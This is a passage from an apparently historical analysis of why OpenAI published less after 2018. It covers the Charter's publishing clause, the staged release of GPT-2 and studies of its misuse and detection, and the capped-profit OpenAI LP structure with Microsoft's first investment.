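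The email is better evidence about Microsoft than about OpenAI. Scott did not write that anyone at OpenAI had told him the new company would be closed, and he may have assumed it. Still, the email slightly supports the structure explanation, because at least one executive whom OpenAI was courting expected a business that sold AI to keep its work private. A month later OpenAI told the public that it would publish less, and gave only safety and security as reasons.

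### Whether the Charter counts as independent evidence

OpenAI finished the Charter while Altman was designing the capped investment.

| Date in 2018 | Raising money | What OpenAI drafted, published or told the public |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Musk rejects the token sale; Altman is working on another structure | |
| 7 March | Scott emails colleagues about the planned commercial arm | |
| 25 March | Zilis notes a cap of 50 times | |
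| 2 April | | Altman sends Musk a draft of the Charter |
| 9 April | | OpenAI publishes the Charter |
| 18 April | | Clark presents it to Congress and calls OpenAI a non-profit |
| 23 April | Zilis notes a subsidiary and a first round within weeks | |
| 11 June | | OpenAI publishes the first GPT with its weights |
| 31 August | Altman sends Musk a term sheet for OpenAI LP | |

Brockman's email of 31 January, in which he told Musk that investors were eager, also contains much of the Charter in rough form. He wrote that OpenAI should recognise a duty to humanity, work harder on safety, refuse to "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", advise governments and provide a public good to researchers. The Charter includes a counterpart to each of these points, but not to his advice that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, and the word "nonprofit" does not appear in it. OpenAI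 wrote instead that it expected to need "substantial resources" and would minimise conflicts of interest among its "employees and stakeholders".

The result was a statement of principles that would suit a company with investors as well as a charity. In 2019, OpenAI required investors in OpenAI LP to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their returns. The Next Web (2020) called the Charter a "realigned vision", which describes what OpenAI wrote about resources better than what it wrote about publishing, because Sutskever and Brockman had both predicted in 2016, before anyone was designing a capped return, that OpenAI would share less, and for the same reason.

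The older emails are the best reason to believe that OpenAI meant what it wrote in the publishing clause. Altman's draft is a weaker reason. OpenAI made a few changes to the text between 2 and 9 April, such as removing the word "creative" from its definition of AGI, but left the sentence on publishing unchanged. Musk, who had by then heard about the cap from Zilis, replied "Sounds fine" to the draft within an hour. Like his "Yup" two years earlier, this reply shows little more than that he had received the text.

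The promise to help a rival also makes it harder to read the Charter as a document written for investors, who would lose money if OpenAI kept the promise. But it may have committed OpenAI to less than it appears to, because OpenAI would decide whether the other project was "value-aligned" and had left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

Zilis wrote on 23 April that the Dota programs were improving so sharply that staff were apparently beginning to worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought, a sign of concern about safety at OpenAI that spring. Sutskever had planned in 2016 for OpenAI to become less open as AGI got closer, so by his reasoning the time to do so was approaching. But Zilis's account came from Altman, who was raising money and had a strong incentive to make progress sound fast.

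OpenAI's next large release is evidence against the simplest version of the structure explanation. Altman wanted to move on the first funding round by early June, and on 11 June OpenAI published the first GPT, including its weights. That would have been an odd choice if OpenAI's leaders had already decided to save its technology for investors who wanted access. But they may not have seen the model as something to sell, since OpenAI presented it as a research result.

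The clause is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders expected to publish less for safety reasons and were willing to announce it. It is much weaker evidence that safety concerns would have led them to publish less without the investors. Clark was correct when he told Congress on 18 April that OpenAI was a non-profit, but five days later Zilis wrote to Musk about a subsidiary. Members of Congress who read the clause could see OpenAI's safety reason but could not have known that there might also be a commercial one.

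### Altman's principles of 2026

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five new headings for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He made no commitment on publishing research, and mentioned open source only once, as software that AI should help to secure. The closest he came to discussing publication was a remark about GPT-2. He wrote that OpenAI had been "nervous" about releasing its weights, and that in retrospect this was "a misplaced worry", though it had led the company to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from the effects. His later view that the fear was unjustified does not settle whether it was sincere.

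In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI listed published research among the public goods it would provide. Altman now described the public benefit as the use of AI systems, and wrote that the goal was to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, this emphasis on access lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change. He did not mention the Charter or say whether OpenAI still stood by its statements there about publishing.

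## GPT-2, withheld in February 2019 and released by November

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's publishing clause ten months after writing it. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that no major laboratory had previously given safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret. On 11 March OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, for which Altman had circulated a term sheet the previous August.

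### What OpenAI published on 14 February

GPT-2 had the same task as the first GPT, but its full version had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights), more than ten times as many. OpenAI trained it on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. To find good pages without paying people to check them, Radford, Wu and colleagues kept only those that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts that had earned at least three points from other users' votes (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019).

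OpenAI had fine-tuned the first GPT for particular tasks, but Radford and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-2 because they wanted to see what it would learn from web text alone. It beat the previous records on 7 of 8 datasets for testing next-word prediction. It could also answer some questions, summarise and translate, though far less well than specialised systems. The researchers trained the model in four sizes, and the larger ones generally did better. On a test of predicting the missing last word of a passage, the smallest model got 46% right and the others, in order of size, got 55%, 60% and 63%.

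Given a headline or an opening line, GPT-2 could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI got a reasonable result about half the time on subjects covered heavily on the web, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. The model often did badly on technical subjects and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

OpenAI published the paper, the weights of the smallest model and the code for generating text. It also posted unfiltered samples from the full model so that outsiders could judge its writing without access to it. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training data and the training code. The smallest model was about the size of the first GPT, so outsiders gained little beyond what they could already download.

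In its announcement of 14 February 2019, *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI listed four kinds of abuse that worried it: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. It quoted the Charter's sentence on publishing and wrote that GPT-2 might be an early instance of the concerns it had forecast there. It also listed good uses, including writing assistants, better chatbots and translation. A company could sell any of these, though OpenAI did not mention doing so.

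OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but did not promise to release anything more.

### From refusal to staged release

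In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family of models from smallest to largest and leaving time between releases to look for misuse.

| Date in 2019 | Size as first announced | Corrected size | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text, samples |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | Text generated by all four models, part of WebText, a simple detector |
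| August | 762 million | 774 million | First version of a technical report, a model legal agreement |
| November | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | Updated report, a stronger detector |

The two columns of sizes describe the same four models. OpenAI had miscounted the parameters, and wrote in the notes to its *gpt-2* software that the original figures were "wrong due to an error". The "345M" model in older articles is therefore the same as the "355M" model in later ones.

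The technical report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) presents staged release as the plan from the start, but the February announcement contains no such plan. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes the May decision as a revision of OpenAI's stance, which fits the documents better. So OpenAI committed itself to the more open policy in May, about two months after it announced a company with investors.

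In May OpenAI explained why it had released the second model. It had considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how much human help that took, what people were already doing with the smallest model, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model equivalent to the second one, and that the second model's risk of misuse was higher than the smallest model's but much lower than the full model's.

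OpenAI also began sharing the two largest models privately. By August it had four academic partners. Cornell University studied whether people believed the generated text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the generated text. OpenAI gave some partners the model itself and others a secure interface for generating text without access to the weights.

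OpenAI's standard agreement with partners allowed only non-commercial research. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds. The terms were reasonable for a company worried about leaks, but they also meant that most of what outsiders learned about the withheld model came from people whose work OpenAI had reviewed.

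In August OpenAI published the update it had promised and released the third model. It reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that research on how readily people believed generated text had made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It still planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or actual misuse changed its mind.

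By November other developers had published larger models. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete test case of staged release. Holding the model back for the last few weeks could no longer have protected many people, so OpenAI may have cared more by then about setting a precedent than about GPT-2 itself.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch ran the best-known test. They had GPT-2 continue the opening of a New York Times article about the American seizure of a North Korean cargo ship 20 times. They picked the three most convincing results and surveyed 500 people, who each read one of the three or the real article. According to Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, a reprint of their article in Foreign Affairs, 72% of readers found the most successful fake credible, compared with 58%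 for the least successful and 83% for the real article. About a quarter of readers would have shared the real story on social media, and the figures for the fakes were similar.

The 72% figure is the best of three results and comes from the 355-million-parameter model, which OpenAI had already released in May, so it is not evidence about the model that OpenAI was withholding. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the later journal article, lists 125 readers per text, so each percentage has a margin of error of seven or eight points.

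The appendix also prints the texts. The researchers wrote that they had screened out stories with obvious errors, such as a congressional committee that does not exist and a claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father, but both errors appear in the stories that readers saw. One story also quotes an official on "comprehensive sports management restoration along the iron road". Most readers believed these texts anyway. Perhaps much of their belief came from the opening, which a Times journalist wrote, or perhaps people who answer surveys for small payments read quickly. In either case, the result shows more about how little sense fluent text needs to make to be believed than about how good GPT-2 was.

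Kreps and McCain then removed the human selection. For each of the three larger models, OpenAI generated 300 stories from the first sentence of the same article, and a program stripped out advertisements and other debris. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10:

- 355 million parameters: 6.07
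- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though the full model received 19 perfect scores and the next largest received 14. Many readers complained that they could not follow the story's logic, and one pointed out that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. Kreps and McCain did not report a score for the real article on this scale, so the models can be compared with each other but not with a journalist.

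OpenAI cited the small gap in scores between the two largest models as a reason for releasing the largest. The argument is sound, but it depends on the 774-million-parameter model already being public. The larger jump, from 6.07 to 6.72, came with that model's release in August, before Kreps and McCain's report on these scores, which is dated October. When a developer releases models in small steps, each can look harmless compared with the one before, and nobody has to justify the total increase.

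In a summary of the journal article, Kreps, McCain and Brundage, the last of whom worked at OpenAI, described a further experiment with news stories about immigration. Readers often found GPT-2's versions credible, but no set of stories changed their attitudes to immigration. The finding came too late to affect the decisions of 2019, but it suggests that OpenAI's original fear was somewhat too strong.

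The Middlebury researchers examined a narrower danger by giving GPT-2 further training on writings from four extremist ideologies: white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist. The resulting models wrote propaganda that mostly kept to the vocabulary and themes of its source, with occasional lapses, as when the white supremacist model argued against Christianity for a few lines. The researchers measured this consistency by comparing keywords and topics. They had not yet tested whether readers could tell the text from real propaganda, or whether it would recruit anyone. Their work is good evidence that malicious users could adapt published weights in this way.

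### Detection and the search for misuse

OpenAI hoped software could detect generated text even if people could not. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector on GPT-2's output and tested it on passages of about 350 words, half of them real web text. It identified the full model's writing with about 95% accuracy. Accuracy was lower on short passages, passing 90% only at about 70 words, and depended on how the text had been generated. Some versions did no better than chance on text generated with a setting that was not in their training data.

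Even 95% accuracy is too low for a website that has to act on the result. If a machine wrote 100 of 10,000 posts, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would correctly flag 95 posts and wrongly flag 495 written by people, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. In August OpenAI estimated that a practical detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy. It published its detector anyway to help researchers, and acknowledged that this would also help people trying to evade it.

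The Middlebury group had a more hopeful result. A detector from another project missed most of the text from their fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even 1 or 2 percent of the posts from a network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to look closer.

OpenAI also watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but few explicit plans and no sign of anyone writing code to do so. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. The researchers believed that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion.

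This method could find only amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that state-backed groups were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2, but that OpenAI could not observe them well or devote much effort to fighting them. They knew that several governments had experimented with language models. OpenAI's November statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" therefore covers the people whom withholding the weights could have stopped, but few of the others.

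### The critics and OpenAI's replies

Some researchers thought the February announcement was a publicity stunt. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called it fearmongering, according to VentureBeat. James Vincent reported further criticism in The Verge (reposted by JL, 2019). Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, complained that OpenAI had shaped the coverage by briefing reporters under embargo before other experts could comment. Headlines described an AI so powerful that OpenAI had to lock it up.

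Miles Brundage, an OpenAI researcher, replied that the company had told journalists about the model's failures and let them try it. He conceded that OpenAI should have distinguished more clearly between GPT-2 and the more capable systems that would follow.

Withholding GPT-2 certainly brought OpenAI attention, and the company's own monitoring suggests that the attention briefly attracted people who might misuse the model. But a publicity stunt would not have required nine months of surveys, legal agreements and detection research. OpenAI may have welcomed the publicity, but its reasoning predated it. The announcement's seven authors included Sutskever, who had predicted in 2016 that OpenAI would share less, and Clark, who had urged Congress to support more caution about releases.

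The complaint about reproducibility was stronger. Other researchers could not check the main results without the model, and few universities could afford to train their own. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, told Vincent that the decision had put academics "at a big disadvantage". She argued that withholding the model would hardly hinder a government with a propaganda budget. Brundage answered that OpenAI was considering ways to let more people test the model, and the partnerships followed. But access for four universities chosen by OpenAI was a poor substitute for a public download.

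In an essay for The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, Hugh Zhang added that OpenAI's example might spread. He argued that even an honest laboratory should publish, because otherwise less honest ones could make claims that nobody could test. He suggested that if OpenAI thought the model was dangerous, it should commit to a release date. OpenAI came close to this in August, when it said it planned a release in "a few months".

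Zhang and Rao also doubted that GPT-2 was dangerous. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool, so he thought the best defence against a deceptive technology was to make people familiar with it. He also pointed out that the unicorns in OpenAI's showpiece news story had one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. He later corrected his essay because he had looked at the wrong page of raw samples, and the right ones were much closer in quality to the stories OpenAI had picked.

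Rao's objection has held up better. He said people who spread fake news mostly copy and paste, so the quality of the writing rarely limits them, and that spam filters check the sender's address and behaviour as well as the words. Solaiman and colleagues eventually reached a similar view, writing that platforms relied heavily on such signals and that a change in how people produce text would not be enough to enable major abuse.

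Brundage's main answer to the doubters was that OpenAI could release the weights later if the fear turned out to be exaggerated, but could not undo their publication. This is a good argument for delay under uncertainty, even if GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but it doesn't help in deciding how long to wait.

Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University called the decision to withhold GPT-2 "amazingly responsible". But Sam Bowman of New York University, who had commented on a draft of the announcement, told Axios that it felt like "a worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed researchers without making anyone much safer in the long run. Whether Bowman was right depends on how long it would take somebody else to build the same model.

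### How long it took to copy GPT-2

The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching company fast.ai, estimated the cost of copying GPT-2 in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). The first GPT had trained for a month on eight graphics processors, so he reasoned that a model ten times larger would need about 80 for a month, or ten rented machines at roughly $5,300 each. That came to around $50,000, and perhaps twice as much with the inevitable mistakes. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months.

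Howard compared publishing the model without warning to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a software flaw before its owners have had time to fix it. He thought a delay would give people time to prepare, but that a foreign power could easily afford to spend $100,000, while the small groups that might build defences could not. He did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. Within a week he told Axios that OpenAI had done the right thing, though it could have explained itself better.

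A public copy appeared in August, six months after the announcement. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They adapted the code of Grover, another laboratory's model, and built their own version of WebText from Reddit links. Google provided the computing free through a research programme, and they valued it at about $50,000, the figure Howard had reached. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most tests, and they published the weights and the dataset.

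They argued that since so many people could do the same, withholding the model protected nobody, and that defenders needed large models because these were the best tools for detecting their own output. Solaiman and colleagues had evidence against the second point, because their most accurate detector was based on a model that does not generate text. The detector still had to be trained on samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published in May.

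Not everyone who copied GPT-2 published the result. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would release his version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. This suggests OpenAI's example had some influence, at least on people who cared what other researchers thought of them.

OpenAI's refusal to publish kept a model of this size off the public internet for about six months. It is unclear whether the delay did any good, since once the larger models were out, nobody seems to have attempted the abuses OpenAI had feared. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that staged release mainly affected attackers with little or moderate skill. Bowman and Anandkumar had said much the same in February, so by the end the two sides disagreed less about the facts than about whether briefly delaying such attackers justified hindering researchers.

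### The Partnership on AI and publication norms

GPT-2's most lasting effect was probably the discussion it started, as OpenAI had hoped, about when researchers should withhold their work. In March 2019 OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, the industry's cooperative body, hosted a meeting on the subject. In June they began a joint project on publication norms, which collected views from companies and from people affected by AI. They had not published the results by November, but Solaiman and colleagues reported that some members were already trying out procedures based on the work. Salesforce, for instance, had drawn on it when deciding to publish a language model.

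Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called the staged release "a useful experiment". OpenAI was a member of his organisation and a partner in the project, so he was not a neutral judge, but some sceptics partly agreed with him. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging the release had achieved little in GPT-2's case because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might still be useful as a precedent.

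Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories tell each other more about unpublished work, but warned that private sharing should not create conflicts of interest in commercial settings. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had not known whether others would soon publish something similar, and afterwards it mostly failed to find out how far attempts to copy the model had got. Without such information, a laboratory has to guess at one of the most important facts in deciding whether to release a model.

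In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who led the 2019 study, wrote that some people still recommended staged release and that serious research on a model's effects took weeks, months or sometimes years. As an example of how staged release can fail, she cited Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer offered a hosted version in 2022 before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

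### What the case says about the three explanations

The safety explanation fits GPT-2 well. OpenAI withheld the first model it thought could do real harm, gave reasons that match the founders' emails and the Charter, and published more as the feared misuse failed to appear and other developers caught up. A nonprofit with no product to protect had recently made a similar choice. Vincent noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, had stopped publishing by default in November 2018.

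The simple version of the structure explanation fits the GPT-2 releases poorly, since OpenAI released all three larger models after it had announced a company with investors. It was not selling GPT-2, but the models it gave away had commercial uses. Outsiders had already built a code-completion tool on GPT-2, and the writing-assistance company Grammarly had published research on using it to correct grammar.

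OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive for withholding GPT-2. The model was easy to copy and soon had larger competitors, so OpenAI lost little by releasing it, and investors might have cared only about what came next. The episode also gave OpenAI practice in letting outsiders use a model without handing it over, because some partners had worked through a secure interface, a small forerunner of the API that OpenAI sold access to in 2020. In the 2019 report, Solaiman and colleagues had described a public API for generating text at scale as a likely development and a "substantial threat", because it would let unskilled people do harm. They did not discuss an API whose owner checks the customers, the approach OpenAI later took to address this concern.

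Competition with Google does little to explain why OpenAI withheld the weights, since Google could have rebuilt the model from the paper, as several other groups did. Competition is a more plausible motive for leaving out training details. OpenAI had published how much computing it used to train the first GPT, but Howard had to guess the figure for GPT-2. Gokaslan and colleagues found few details on how OpenAI had cleaned its data, and they could not reach the GPT-2 researchers for clarification despite repeated attempts.

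| Part | First GPT, June 2018 | GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-2, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Published | Published | Published |
| Weights | Published | Smallest of four models | All four models |
| Code for the main training run | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training data | Named but not released | Described but not released | About 3% released, with a list of the 1,000 largest sources |

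By November GPT-2 was about as open as the first GPT had been, and slightly more open in its data. The training code and most of WebText remained unpublished, and OpenAI's final announcement gave no reason. Once the full weights were public, fear of misuse was a weak reason to withhold the rest, unless OpenAI worried that it would help somebody train a larger model. A company worried about rivals would have the same reason. But OpenAI had held back the same parts of the first GPT, when it was still purely a nonprofit, and it may have withheld WebText simply to avoid republishing millions of pages that belonged to other people.

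## OpenAI LP and Microsoft's first investment, 2019

OpenAI announced OpenAI LP on 11 March 2019, 25 days after it announced GPT-2 and withheld the full model. It had registered the partnership in September 2018, and its leaders had been discussing it since before then, so the partnership could have influenced the decision about GPT-2. The partnership's terms determined whose interests counted when OpenAI decided what to publish.

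### How the partnership worked

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business, and limited partners, who mostly supply money and share the profits. The OpenAI Nonprofit was the general partner of OpenAI LP, and investors and employees were the limited partners. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company, which had around 100 staff working on capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy. The nonprofit kept its educational programmes and some policy work.

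OpenAI (2019) said in its announcement that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while still serving its mission. According to OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk (2025), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had estimated that developing AGI would take $10 billion, and during 2018 the board considered how to change the organisation to attract that much.

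OpenAI LP owed its "primary fiduciary obligation" to the Charter. A fiduciary obligation is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit, and the managers of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its shareholders. Every investor and employee in OpenAI LP signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. A large purple box at the start of the paperwork drew attention to this term. Altman told Musk that all the investors were clear they "should never expect a profit".

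This duty left OpenAI's managers free to release a valuable model or withhold it. The Charter commits OpenAI to providing public goods, but it also says that OpenAI expects to publish less. An investor who had signed would have had little ground for complaint if OpenAI gave away a valuable model because the Charter called for it, but nobody could use the Charter to make OpenAI do so.

Each investor negotiated a cap on returns in advance. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment. The technology news site TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who puts in $10 million and reaches the cap at $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. If the share came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

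The cap made no difference until an investor had earned a hundredfold return. Before then, an extra dollar of revenue was worth as much to an investor in OpenAI LP as to a shareholder in any other company. TechCrunch thought a multiple of 10 or 20 might have achieved many of the same goals, and reported that some people considered the structure "limited" in name only. OpenAI answered that AGI, if it came, would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company owed its backers, and that later rounds would have lower caps. This was a reasonable plan for sharing an enormous fortune, but it did not weaken the ordinary commercial reasons for keeping a product private before that fortune arrived.

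The last safeguard was a voting rule. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In March 2019 the board had eight members:

- three employees: Brockman, Sutskever and Altman
- five outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Sue Yoon and Tasha McCauley

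At most three of the eight board members could therefore have had a stake, and any who did could not have voted on payments to investors.

Giving away a model that the company could sell looks like a conflict of this kind, so the rule seems to cover some decisions about publishing. But OpenAI gave only payouts as an example and did not explain who would decide whether a conflict existed. The rule can also have an effect only if a decision reaches the board. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, McCauley and another director, Helen Toner, found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to GeekWire. Altman called that launch a "research preview" of existing technology. The launch came more than three years after the 2019 announcement, but that announcement had not revived Altman's 2015 plan to require the board's consent before any dangerous release.

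The new structure also gave employees what OpenAI called "startup-like equity", which may have affected openness more than the investors did. Researchers at the charity had built their reputations by publishing and did not profit from revenue. From 2019, many of the people who decided what to release could expect to become richer if the company held back work it could sell. Under OpenAI's paperwork they had to put the Charter first, but they judged for themselves what the Charter required.

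### When the company began

According to OpenAI's counterclaims, the company now called OpenAI OpCo, LLC, was formed in Delaware on 19 September 2018 as OpenAI, L.P. That was three months after OpenAI published the first GPT with its weights, and nearly five months before it withheld GPT-2. Anyone can check the date in the state's register.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave evidence at the 2026 trial that the partnership was already in use in 2018, not just registered. He testified that later in 2018 he had dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive, and learned that OpenAI had created a "capped profit" structure and was raising $500 million. He also learned that Altman was leaving Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm Altman ran, to lead OpenAI full time. According to GeekWire, Scott found the structure "surprising and interesting"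 and had never seen one like it.

The public heard none of this until March. On the day of the announcement, Jack Clark, by then OpenAI's policy director, told TechCrunch, "we've been talking to everyone involved for more than a year about this". His account dates the talks back to early 2018, which is consistent with Brockman's January email about a new fundraising structure and the notes Zilis sent Musk that spring.

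In an email to Musk on 17 December 2018, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was making "fast progress on language" and that he hoped it could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot in the next year. He also wrote that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI announced GPT-2 eight weeks later.

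The argument that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 before the conversion is therefore wrong. It relies on the date the conversion was publicly announced, and the partnership had existed for months by then. The people who decided to withhold the model also knew about the partnership. Clark, who helped write the GPT-2 announcement, had by his own account been involved in the talks for over a year, and Sutskever, who also helped write it, later signed the announcement of OpenAI LP with Brockman.

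The company did not necessarily cause the decision to withhold GPT-2, since OpenAI had published the first GPT while the talks were under way. The legal entity and the first investors did arrive between the two models, which could support the view that the new structure led to the decision. But GPT-2 was also the first language model that OpenAI thought dangerous, and two models are too few to separate the causes.

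Altman's email also counts against commercial pressure, because he told Musk that OpenAI "should have enough for the next ~2 years even with aggressive growth". With two years' money, OpenAI did not need to earn anything from GPT-2. Musk disagreed about how much money OpenAI needed, writing on 26 December that it was "billions per year immediately or forget it", and Altman was evidently looking for far more than two years' funding.

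Critics linked OpenAI LP to GPT-2 as soon as OpenAI announced the new company. Alex Irpan, in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, which he wrote on 12 March 2019 and published later, thought the attacks on OpenAI LP were largely an extension of the attacks on GPT-2. These critics already believed that OpenAI used publicity to exaggerate its research, and they now saw it turning "research goodwill" into money for processors. Others felt betrayed that a laboratory that had promised to stand above profit was breaking its promise. They asked what would prevent the limit on returns from rising from 100 times to 1,000 times. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind the capped-profit structure.

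Irpan was cautiously in favour, and he gave the most useful explanation of why the two sides talked past each other. Someone who believes that AGI may arrive within about ten years, mainly through larger computers, will find everything OpenAI did reasonable. On this view, OpenAI needed the money, and the cap and the charity's control were attempts to limit the damage. Irpan thought the critics understood this argument but didn't think OpenAI believed it. He added that outsiders were not obliged to take a company at its word, and that from the outside OpenAI looked much like earlier companies that had misled their investors. The dispute over GPT-2 also depends on whether OpenAI was sincere, which the terms of a partnership cannot settle.

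### The draft that Musk saw

Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 6 March 2019, five days before it was published. The published text kept most of the draft, but some of the changes concerned money.

| Subject | Draft, 6 March | Published text, 11 March |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for a new structure | OpenAI had not managed to raise enough as a nonprofit, and feared that becoming a for-profit would mean giving up its mission | No existing legal structure "strikes the right balance" |
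| Current work | New AI technologies, "not commercial products" | The same |
| Long-term income | OpenAI hopes to work this out only after creating safe AGI | The same |
| Income before then | Open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing" | Nothing |
| Later changes to the structure | Nothing | OpenAI may update it "as the world changes" |
| Publishing research | Nothing | Nothing |

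The remark about licensing was in brackets at the end of a sentence, and OpenAI may have cut it simply because it undermined the rest. The company was saying it would think about income only after building AGI, and the remark named a source of income it would accept sooner. But without the remark, readers of the published text could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had no plans to sell anything for many years, when its leaders had considered licensing acceptable and written that down.

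Altman's covering note makes the omission more significant. He told Musk that OpenAI had tested the structure on potential investors for the next round, who seemed to like it, and that "we are now discussing a multi-billion dollar investment". He had been working on a deal with Microsoft since at least December. The agreement OpenAI announced with Microsoft in July included licensing.

OpenAI has changed the published page since 2019, so comparing it with the draft requires some care. The page now lists Shivon Zilis as a director in March 2019, but the draft and TechCrunch's same-day report both list Sue Yoon. OpenAI could have altered other sentences too. But the passages TechCrunch copied that day match the current page, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to remove a remark about licensing later, when it was openly selling its technology.

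Neither version mentions publishing. OpenAI wrote that its day-to-day work was "not changing" and that it would share the benefits of AGI with the world, but it neither promised to keep releasing papers, code or models nor warned that it would stop. Less than a month earlier it had quoted the Charter's publishing clause to explain why it was withholding GPT-2, so it is unlikely to have overlooked the subject. TechCrunch opened its report by suggesting that OpenAI "may not be quite so open going forward", though it still expected OpenAI to publish important papers.

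Leaving out publishing doesn't show whether OpenAI's leaders intended the company to restrict it. They would have left it out if they thought the two subjects were unrelated, but they would also have had a strong reason not to announce a plan to restrict publication. The draft does show that OpenAI was willing to earn money by licensing its technology in the month after it withheld GPT-2, and a licence is worth little if everyone can download the same thing free.

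### Why Microsoft invested

In early 2018 Scott worried that talks with OpenAI would be "a big distraction". By June 2019 he and Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, were asking the company's board to approve a $1 billion investment. Their confidential memo, which became an exhibit at the trial, was mainly about Google. Scott warned that Google had pulled ahead by training its models on its own specialised infrastructure, and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. According to an appendix, "gaps in experience and talent" would make it slow and risky for Microsoft to build such a programme alone.

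Scott also wanted what he called a "frontier AI workload" for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, meaning a customer with such large demands that meeting them would teach Microsoft what to build. Google's own researchers filled that role for Google. In an email to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates, Scott wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he compared the two companies' ability to train models.

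According to Nadella's deposition, Gates was not convinced and wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". Nadella said that he and Scott drove the decision in the end, because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. If his account is right, the GPT models helped bring in the money, and the detailed paper OpenAI published on GPT-2 that February may have helped attract Microsoft.

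These documents clearly show that Microsoft feared falling behind Google, but they don't show that OpenAI's researchers withheld anything for the same reason.

### What the $1 billion bought

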